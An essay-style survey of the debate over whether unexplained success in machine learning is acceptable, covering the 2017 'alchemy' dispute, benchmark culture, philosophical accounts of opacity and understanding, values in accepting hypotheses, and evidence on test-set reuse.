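# Whether unexplained success in machine learning is acceptable

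## The dispute over progress without understanding

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people obtain programs from data instead of writing them by hand. To make a program that reads handwritten digits, a researcher collects thousands of images labelled with the right answers, and a training method searches for a function that turns the images into the answers. The trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Such models recognise speech, translate between languages and predict the shapes of proteins, but the people who build them often cannot say why they work. Researchers have advanced the field largely by trying methods and keeping the ones that score best on shared tests.

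Researchers have argued for decades about whether unexplained success in machine learning is acceptable, partly because "acceptable" can mean several things. A good score might justify believing a model's answer but not justify a hospital acting on it. Even if it justified both, the work behind the model might still fall short of science. Critics hold that success without an explanation is unreliable, or at least unfinished. Defenders answer that working methods have usually come before theory, and that the field would have missed its best ideas if researchers had waited for theory first.

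### What training produces

Most of the argument concerns deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce the set-up to four ingredients. There is an architecture, which is a chain of simple mathematical operations with adjustable parameters; a dataset of examples; an objective, the loss, that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones; and a learning rule that changes the parameters so as to bring the loss down. The parameters start as random numbers. The learning rule then repeats one small step a great many times:

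$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and a person can understand every part of it.

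A researcher can record every parameter at every step, and Simon and colleagues count that as a reason to expect a theory one day. But the recorded values are hard to interpret. A parameter with the value 0.037 is one of millions, sometimes trillions, of factors that jointly produce the answers, so it cannot be read as a rule or a reason. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. In the older approach, a psychiatrist helps to choose the quantities that a program will take from a brain scan, such as cortical thickness, and a colleague can dispute the choice. In the newer approach, the network builds its own features from the pixels, by the same kind of optimisation that sets its other parameters, and it is hard to tell whether those features correspond to any psychiatric concept. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor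 in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that interpretation is easier in physics because an electron has mass and spin, whereas the features inside a network are points in a space of very many dimensions, with no ready interpretation.

Philosophers call a process opaque when people do not know the steps that matter for judging its result. Simon and colleagues prefer the word "complex", since nothing is concealed. Under either name, people can see the model's numbers but cannot tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

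### How scores became the proof of progress

People can test such a model, and a benchmark makes the test public and repeatable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem that fixes what the model has to predict, a standard dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify which digit, from 0 to 9, a small greyscale image shows. The metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that the model gets right. Those images are held out of training, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by memorising the answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or about thirteen mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 evaluation images, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

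*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that "anything goes" on the training set. A method that its inventor understands thoroughly therefore competes on the leaderboard on equal terms with one found by accident.

This indifference to reasons suited the early funders of artificial intelligence research, one of the main ones being the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Researchers attracted money by promising results. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers also expected to solve translation and object recognition within months or years. When these predictions failed, funding began to decline.

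*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech researcher, describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, did the most to stop American research on machine translation and speech recognition. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to end its funding of machine translation. Three years later, he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and yielded no sure knowledge. He concluded that "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce thought engineering ahead of the basic science was a waste of time and money, and most American laboratories withdrew to very small problems or left the field.

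From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms on fixed training and testing material, using automatically calculated metrics. Charles Wayne took up the idea when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, and made whole research groups compete on the same task, an approach that became the Common Task Framework. Liberman thinks the first motive was simply to convince sceptics that nobody was fooling anybody, and he recalls researchers complaining that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests let newcomers enter the field, and they gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress that could justify decades of steady funding even while no one had a product to sell. By 2010, many small improvements, without any major breakthrough, had made speech recognition and translation good enough for many uses.

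Pierce had complained of deceit and a lack of science in the field. Shared test sets addressed the deceit but did not directly supply the science, and the field made considerable progress without it.

Scores, at first a funder's safeguard, then became the field's usual measure of progress. Hardt and Recht recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that DARPA's speech programme led to TIMIT, an influential speech benchmark. The image-recognition contests of the 2010s played the same role for deep learning. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language technology, remembered early DARPA grants as money for wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, and the agency's attitude under its director from 2001 as "show me the metrics". Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that a new algorithm is now justified largely by beating the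 best existing score. This has a drawback even for people who like benchmarks. In a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson argue that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

### The alchemy exchange of 2017

The best-known dispute over progress without understanding began in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's leading conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant this as both praise and criticism. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he said that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and a number of medicines, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold.

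The evidence was mostly about gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all deep learning models. Rahimi showed three cases in which training went wrong after changes that should have been harmless, and a small two-layer network on which gradient descent failed to reach even a local minimum of the loss. He also mentioned batch normalization, a technique that worked very well but that nobody could properly explain. Within days, Rahimi and Recht (2017) conceded in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that one of the three cases was a software bug, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero. The other two cases still stood. In those, changing only the order in which the computer added up its numbers had led training to very different solutions. The small-network example also stood. A colleague had objected that its data were absurdly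 ill-conditioned, but Rahimi and Recht saw similar behaviour after making them far less so.

A few such cases show that the tools are fragile in places, but not that they generally fail, and on the benchmarks they plainly did not. The addendum's more damaging observation is that practitioners adjust the design of their models until gradient descent can train them, so an optimiser that fits the training data faster can give worse test results. Gradient descent need not be inherently better than other optimisers, since people have selected models that suit it. A leaderboard cannot reveal this because it scores the whole system, not the contribution of each part.

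Rahimi and Recht stressed that the rigour they wanted meant controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, more than theorems. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. Hutson (2018), in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, described what this would involve. Researchers should run ablation studies, deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. They should also break down overall scores by type of case, since a gain on some cases can hide a loss on others. Recht wanted toy problems small enough to explain clearly. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind wanted less emphasis on competitive testing, because a paper that beat a benchmark was more likely to be published than one that helped explain how the software worked.

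Rahimi conceded in the talk that alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. He worried that the same methods had moved into health care and public debate, where he wanted systems that rested on verifiable knowledge. Much of the later argument depends on his concession, because it means that the acceptable amount of ignorance varies with the use.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. Devices have almost always come before their theory, he said, with the steam engine and the aeroplane among his examples, and he likened blaming the field for this to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics. He explained that theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated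 one until it has practical importance.

LeCun's other argument came from experience. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning roughly that its surface has many valleys, and no theorem guaranteed that gradient descent would find a good one. The networks worked anyway. By LeCun's account, the field still dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, like someone looking for lost keys under a street light despite knowing they fell somewhere else. LeCun was a party to that history, but the setback was real, and it affected the methods that later won. His argument is weaker as a response to Rahimi and Recht, who had asked for more effort on explanation and had said outright that they did not want invention to slow down. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," LeCun replied in Hutson's article. He argued that effort is limited and that spending too much of it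 on understanding would hold back new techniques.

Within hours the two sides had moved closer. Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was one of teaching. Newcomers saw something like magic, he said, because experts talked about whole models and never about small building blocks. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important and sped everyone up. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks existed. He suggested there might be none for the same reason that the three-body problem in astronomy has no general solution in a neat formula.

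That doubt is more serious than the insults, though the three-body example supports Rahimi more than LeCun may have intended. Astronomers lack a formula for the motion of three bodies, but they know the laws that govern it and can calculate where the bodies will go, so hardly anyone would call their work alchemy. LeCun has since sounded more hopeful. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported his view that AI research was in a necessary adolescent phase, of a kind seen before in the history of science. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a teacher of cryptography had similarly compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory.

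### Earlier forms of the quarrel

Statisticians had already debated much of this. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures in his profession. The first assumes that a particular random process generated the data and tries to identify it. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and thought their commitment to it had produced irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions and had kept them from working on interesting problems. David Cox, one of the most eminent statisticians in the first culture, replied that predictive success was not the primary basis for choosing a model. Breiman wanted statisticians to use a wider set of tools, but machine learning, which developed within the second culture, came to rely almost entirely on that culture's methods.

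Linguists had their own version of this dispute. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that no statistical model could tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, from the same words in reverse order. He reasoned that neither string had ever occurred in English, so any such model would rule out both. Liberman notes that later work showed this to be false of statistical models in general. Chomsky kept his underlying objection, and at a symposium at MIT in 2011 he said that statistical models of language succeeded only in a peculiar new sense, by approximating a mass of unanalysed data. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in an essay whose title borrowed Breiman's phrase "two cultures". He granted that engineering success is not the aim of science, but argued that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. But *Position*,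 a paper Norvig co-wrote with Lotfi, Iranmanesh and others, argues that a field that selects ideas only by benchmark scores loses those whose value would have become clear later.

In 2026 both sides can still find support in the field. Simon and colleagues describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", with theory playing little part in daily practice. Nguyen finds that the field has come to use testing as a substitute for understanding, while other engineering builds on understanding. Yet Simon and colleagues also see the beginnings of a theory in laws that predict how error falls as a model grows and in rules for applying settings from small models to large ones.

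## What can go unexplained, and what it means to accept it

Rahimi's complaint that nobody could properly explain batch normalization was about a training method. A doctor who asks why a program marked a scan as cancerous is asking instead what one particular trained model computes. A biologist who asks why proteins fold as they do is asking about the world, and she may still have no answer even if a program predicts every shape correctly.

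People on both sides of the debate tend to use "understanding" for several things that philosophers distinguish. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a further distinction, between explaining how a model arrived at a prediction and explaining the phenomenon it predicts.

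### The method, the model and the phenomenon

Any of these explanations can be missing while the others are available. In 1978 the economist Ray Fair published a model of American elections in which a strong economy keeps the governing party in power. He used ordinary regression, which statisticians understand thoroughly, and anyone can read the resulting equation. But the equation doesn't explain why voters behave this way. Creel reports that later researchers found the correlation fairly robust but did not consider it a satisfying theory, because nobody had clarified the underlying processes.

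In climate science, people often cannot explain the trained model. Detailed physical simulations of clouds and convection take so much computing time that some teams run them for a limited set of cases and then train a model to imitate the results. The scientists wrote the simulation's equations, so they know how the process they are imitating works. If they use a kernel method, an older technique with a well-developed theory of why it generalises to new cases, they also understand the training. But the resulting function is a weighted sum of comparisons with many thousands of training examples, and nobody can tell by looking at it how it handles humidity.

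We need a toy example to isolate ignorance of the training method. A network of a few neurons can learn to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. The rule needs no explanation, and a student can work out by hand how the trained network carries it out. But the student still wouldn't know why gradient descent got from random parameters to the right ones. Gradient descent can fail in small networks, as in Rahimi's two-layer example, and Nguyen finds only partial accounts of why it usually succeeds in large ones.

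Large neural networks in science often leave people without any of the three explanations, which makes it hard to tell which missing explanation is causing the problem. Srećković and colleagues, whose argument Buijsman and Durán set out, think that one missing explanation causes another, because scientists who cannot find out which correlations a model relies on cannot design experiments to test whether those correlations are causal. The model's obscurity therefore also keeps them from explaining the phenomenon. The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees because she thinks the evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon is what matters.

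### Opacity and understanding

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant can depend on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if, given the kind of creature that person is, they could never know all the relevant elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group could examine and justify every step of the computation.

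On this definition, opacity depends as much on what people know as on the machine. A network can become less opaque without any change to its parameters if researchers learn to read it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, warns that writers on AI do not always separate the two, and use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it.

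Humphreys attributed much of the opacity of computation to its speed and complexity. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. Slowing the computation down would not help much either. In a fairly small network, a patient person could trace an image through thousands of neurons and predict the classification, but still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron had contributed.

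Creel therefore divides transparency by what a person knows about the program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. The builders of large climate models can lose it as they add "kludges", local fixes that have no theoretical motive but keep the program from failing. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what their calculation was supposed to be, but they found coding errors that their colleagues had missed when they ran it through two standard software packages and compared the results. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal that.

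A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others, so a demand for "transparency" that doesn't specify the kind is too vague to act on. Neural networks mainly lack functional transparency. According to Ratti, Humphreys later called this representational opacity. The network's representations are implicit and spread over many neurons, so people cannot tell what the representations refer to without further inference.

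Opacity is a lack of knowledge about a process, but knowing more facts about a process does not always mean understanding it. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules passes this test. A physicist can see, without writing down an equation, that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise.

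Other philosophers, especially James Woodward, test understanding by asking whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. This test fits well with de Regt's. Someone who understands a gas, for example, can answer questions about what would happen if the container were twice as large or if half the gas leaked out. Mechanistic understanding, in the sense of knowing a thing's parts and how they produce its behaviour, is valuable largely because it helps people answer such questions.

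The climate case shows why a lack of explanation matters. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained to stand in for a detailed physical simulation. It was highly accurate on its test data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond the range of its training data. This is a serious limitation in a tool for studying a warming climate. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that the network failed because it doesn't represent the physical processes. In older models, that representation constrains the predictions. Physical models can also fail in new conditions, but a scientist can at least reason about which of a model's assumptions would no longer hold in a warmer ocean.

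### Foretelling without explaining

Philosophers often use the barometer to illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation. When the reading drops sharply, a storm often follows, so a sailor who trusts the barometer will do better than one who ignores it. But the falling reading does not cause the storm. The weather system that brings the storm comes with a fall in atmospheric pressure, which moves the needle.

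The difference appears when somebody interferes. If S is a storm and B is a low barometer reading, P(S | B) is well above P(S), so a low reading is evidence of a storm. But if a sailor puts the barometer in a sealed box and pumps out the air, the reading falls and the chance of a storm stays at P(S). A person who knew only the record of readings and storms could not tell these two situations apart.

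This is a practical weakness even without tampering. Air pressure falls with height, so carrying a barometer 250 metres up a hill lowers its reading by about 30 hectopascals, as much as it might fall before a serious storm at sea level. A sailor who knows why the instrument works will correct for the climb, but one who relies only on its long and excellent record at sea will expect a storm and take shelter unnecessarily. The move from sea to hill is an example of what machine learning researchers call a distribution shift.

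Babylonian astronomy is a grander example, because the forecasting was so much harder. Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses tend to recur after 223 months, counting each month from one new moon to the next. A month of this kind lasts on average about 29.5306 days, so the cycle comes to

$$223 \times 29.5306 \approx 6585.32 \text{ days},$$

or eighteen years and about eleven days. Modern writers call this the Saros. The leftover third of a day means that the next eclipse comes roughly eight hours later in the day, when the moon may be below the horizon. The leftover also varies, between about six and nine hours, as Brack-Bernsen and Steele, in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, explain. One clay tablet contains a rule for it, a quantity that climbs steadily to a maximum and then descends steadily again over eighteen years.

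The results were good. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* compares forty recorded predictions of lunar eclipses with modern computation. More than half match real eclipses, not necessarily visible from Babylon, in which the moon entered the Earth's full shadow. Most of the rest match fainter eclipses in which the moon passed only through the outer part of the shadow.

An astronomer can do all this by counting and adding, but explaining why it works takes geometry. The moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees, so most full moons pass above or below the Earth's shadow. A lunar eclipse happens only when the moon is full near a point where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. After 223 months, the moon returns almost exactly to the same phase and the same crossing point. Someone who knows this geometry, and not just the number 223, can say that without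 the tilt there would be a lunar eclipse every month, and can explain why each chain of eclipses spaced eighteen years apart must eventually end.

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared the Babylonians with the early Greek philosophers of Ionia, who had bold ideas about what the heavens were and how they worked but could forecast very little. Toulmin thought the Greeks were closer to the heart of science, and that forecasting was a craft that science might or might not make possible.

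Historians are less sure of Toulmin's example than philosophers have been. The historian John Steele (2025) writes in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* that specialists agree Babylonian astronomy was a science, while some non-specialists hold that science was a uniquely Greek invention. Much of their disagreement is about whether the Babylonians had theories or only fitted numbers to observations. The rule for the varying length of the Saros suggests that this contrast is too neat, because anyone using the rule is already treating the irregularity as having a structure of its own. Toulmin's example still supports the narrower point that the Babylonians could predict eclipses very well without any geometrical picture of why they occur.

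### Grounds for belief, grounds for action and scientific credit

People who ask whether unexplained success in machine learning is acceptable may be asking whether to believe a result, how to act on it, or whether it deserves scientific credit. The same questions apply to Babylonian forecasts. An official could reasonably believe a forecast because earlier ones had come true, but how he should act on it depended on what he stood to lose. The historians are arguing about whether the forecasters had achieved something as scientists, and neither of those points settles that.

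Belief and action come apart in a small example from Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. A skater is four times as confident that the ice on a lake will hold as that it will break, which makes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, each worth one unit, the expected value of going out is

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6,$$

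and the skater should go. If the water is deep and falling in would be ten times as bad, the sum becomes 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the skater should stay on the bank. The evidence about the ice, and the skater's confidence in it, are the same both times.

Jeffrey was replying to a well-known argument that scientists cannot keep the consequences of error out of their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

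Decision theory makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and b the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and rejecting has an expected cost of pb, so accepting is better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly might be with belt buckles, any p above 0.5 is enough. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, p must exceed 0.999. Rudner saw the same choice in everyday statistics, where researchers have to pick a significance level before they can reject a hypothesis, and the usual levels are mostly a matter of custom. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

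Jeffrey accepted the reasoning but used it to reject the premise that scientists should accept hypotheses. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample of polio vaccine and must decide whether to accept that the whole batch is free of live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. No single verdict suits both, and applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. The difficulty is worse for a general law of nature, because people will use it in countless decisions that nobody can foresee. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should instead say how probable a hypothesis is and let the physician and the vet each weigh the consequences of being wrong.

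Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who announces a probability of 0.95 is accepting a hypothesis about the probability, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another was that textbooks simply state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. He conceded that the difficulties he listed might be fatal. The philosopher Katie Steele later granted, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that critics had found real faults in Rudner's reasoning, but she defended his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

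Jeffrey's division of labour seems to suit machine learning, because so many models already produce probabilities. A program might give a scan a 3% chance of showing cancer. Its developers need not know how much harm a missed tumour does; one clinic can recall every patient above 2% and another can set the line at 5%. But somebody still has to accept that about three in a hundred scans with that score show cancer, and that this will stay true with a different scanner and different patients. Developers can check the figure on held-out data, but they have no dependable way to know when new scans have become too unlike the old ones, because, as Nguyen notes, researchers lack a robust general account of when an input falls outside the range of the training data. Rudner's question therefore returns when a clinic has to decide how much checking is enough before it relies on the figure, and the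 answer depends on how badly a wrong figure could harm patients.

Rahimi used the same reasoning when he said alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. A clinic can decide how much evidence to demand based on how much harm an error would do. But the amount of harm does not determine whether a long record of correct answers is the right kind of evidence, or whether knowing the mechanism would add something that more testing could not.

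### Testing in place of understanding

Whether unexplained success deserves scientific credit is a separate question, and Nguyen offers the most developed recent account of how AI fares on it. He divides rigor into three kinds. Conceptual rigor is clarity about basic terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigor is the discipline that turns findings into scientific knowledge, and he judges it by whether researchers can reproduce and explain results and predict new ones. Operational rigor is the ability to build systems that perform reliably, through testing, monitoring and sound design. Aeronautical engineers use it to make sure an aircraft behaves as a well-understood theory requires. AI researchers often have no such theory, so Nguyen sees their testing as a substitute for understanding.

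Nguyen himself remarks that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete accounts of their mechanisms, and that nobody calls them alchemy. He adds that operational rigor in medicine supports reliable outcomes despite partial understanding. If so, AI is not the only field that uses careful tests to make up for missing theory, and something else must explain why people still call it alchemy.

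Nguyen's first reason is that researchers cannot divide a neural network into levels and study each separately, as biologists can study a cell without settling questions about atoms. When a network behaves oddly, the cause may lie in single neurons, the way layers interact, the optimisation, the training data or some mixture of these. This does separate deep learning from medicine. A doctor who cannot say how a drug relieves pain may still know how the body absorbs it, which organ clears it and what an overdose does, and so has some idea of what remains unknown. Nguyen's second reason, the contrast between a network's features and the properties of an electron, does less to separate deep learning from neuroscience, where researchers also record from cells whose activity has no obvious meaning.

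Nguyen gives a better reason elsewhere in his paper. Practical and ethical limits prevent medical researchers from trying thousands of variants on patients and keeping whichever scores best. Machine learning researchers do this with models all the time, and training is itself a search for parameters that score well. A clinical trial mainly checks a treatment that someone has already devised, while a benchmark also influences what people build next. Nguyen's claim therefore holds best in a narrower form. In many fields people trust a product because of tests instead of theory, and in AI testing has also taken over much of theory's role in design. He makes an exception for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend, where he thinks good test scores will not be enough.

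Even in that form, the substitution is incomplete. Nguyen counts scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, as a real gain in epistemic rigor because they have held over many orders of magnitude. They are also much like the Saros, a regularity that people found in the record and extended forward before anyone agreed on why it holds. Toulmin would have called that foresight, and Nguyen can give the field partial credit for it because he includes prediction among the marks of scientific knowledge.

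## What a benchmark score is evidence for

A benchmark score records how a model did on a fixed set of examples whose answers people already know. Nobody needs a model for those, so testing can replace understanding, as Nguyen thinks it does in AI, only if the score supports conclusions about new examples. Each of those conclusions requires assumptions that the score cannot provide.

### From the sample to the population

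The most modest conclusion is that the model will do about as well on further examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a problem of statistical estimation. The empirical error is the average penalty over the n examples in the evaluation set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here f is the model, x_i is an example, y_i is its correct answer and ℓ is the scoring rule. If ℓ charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. The expected error is the same average over the whole population from which the examples came:

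$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can observe the expected error directly, because that would take infinitely many examples. The empirical error is a good estimate of it under three conditions. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. The examples must be drawn independently from a single distribution. And there must be enough examples for chance variation to average out.

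None of these conditions depends on how the model works. The law of large numbers, which justifies the estimate, therefore gives a sound statistical reason to trust a model nobody can explain, as long as new examples come from the same population as the old ones.

Suppose a model gets 92% of 10,000 held-out examples right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0027,$$

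and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, or about half a percentage point. The true accuracy is probably between 91.5% and 92.5%.

A leaderboard compares many models, and the more there are, the likelier it is that one of them was lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the damage. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one empirical error is wrong by ε or more is at most

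$$2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 with 10,000 examples gives a margin of 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. The margin for one model is wider than half a point because the inequality must hold for any model accuracy. Testing many models therefore widens the margin surprisingly little, provided that nobody chose them based on earlier scores.

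In practice, researchers look at a score, change the model and test again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes a model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

An extreme case shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a test score. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were decided by coin tosses, so no one can expect to score better than 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, and nearly all score within a point of 50%. The contestant then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which puts those sets slightly above it, and answers each question by majority vote across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

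In general, when people choose models in response to earlier scores, the worst-case error in a score grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of times they have consulted the test set and n is the number of test examples (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*). For 1,000 queries and 10,000 examples, that is √0.1, or about 32 points. Leaving constant factors aside, this bound guarantees very little, since a score of 92% would be compatible with a true accuracy of 60%.

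### Why reused test sets lasted

By this reasoning, scores on popular benchmarks should have stopped being reliable years ago. ImageNet, the benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s, tests how well a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images and probably consulted them thousands of times more while adjusting their models. They adopted batch normalization, Rahimi's example of unexplained success, because it raised ImageNet scores. If those scores had mostly measured how well models fit those particular images, researchers would have had little reason to believe in the technique.

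Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new ImageNet test set. They took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

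Recht and colleagues split the drop into parts. Write L for the error, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations behind them. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

L_S − L_D is the effect of adapting models to the old test set, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of drawing images from a slightly different population, and L_D′ − L_S′ is chance variation in the new sample. Chance cannot account for 11 points, because with 10,000 new images it should amount to about one point either way.

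Adaptation is harder to rule out, since one model's drop could come from either remaining source, but comparing models helps. Researchers had tuned the later models against the old test set for longer, so if adaptation were the cause, those models should have lost more. Instead, AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and the best model by only 10.7. Across all the models, new accuracy followed old accuracy along a straight line with a slope of 1.11, so a gain of ten points on the old images meant a gain of about eleven on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidates. Recht had called "because it worked" a justification of last resort two years earlier, but these results are evidence that leaderboards worked. The argument assumes that later models had adapted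 more, which is a natural reading of a decade of competition.

Prediction contests hosted by the company Kaggle provide similar evidence from outside ImageNet. Each test set has a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which alone decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared scores on the two parts in 120 contests. Even among the top entries, the difference was usually small, for example less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions tended to have obvious defects, such as a public test set of only 90 examples or data from only seven people.

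Researchers have since found several reasons why practice went so much better than the worst case. One is that having a thousand classes makes cheating difficult. Learning that an answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right one, but ruling out one label for an ImageNet photograph leaves 999 others. The best attack that Feldman and colleagues devised inflated an ImageNet score by only about three points after 5,000 queries, and they doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident.

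Another reason is that the competing models were much alike. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) counted how often pairs of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about a picture. Models with these accuracies would have agreed 62% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but they agreed 85% of the time. A new model that repeats most of its predecessor's mistakes adds little chance of getting a higher score by luck. The paper also mentions earlier work by Blum and Hardt, who showed that researchers extract less information from a test set if they react only when they beat the previous best score. Mania and colleagues think the full explanation probably combines several such factors.

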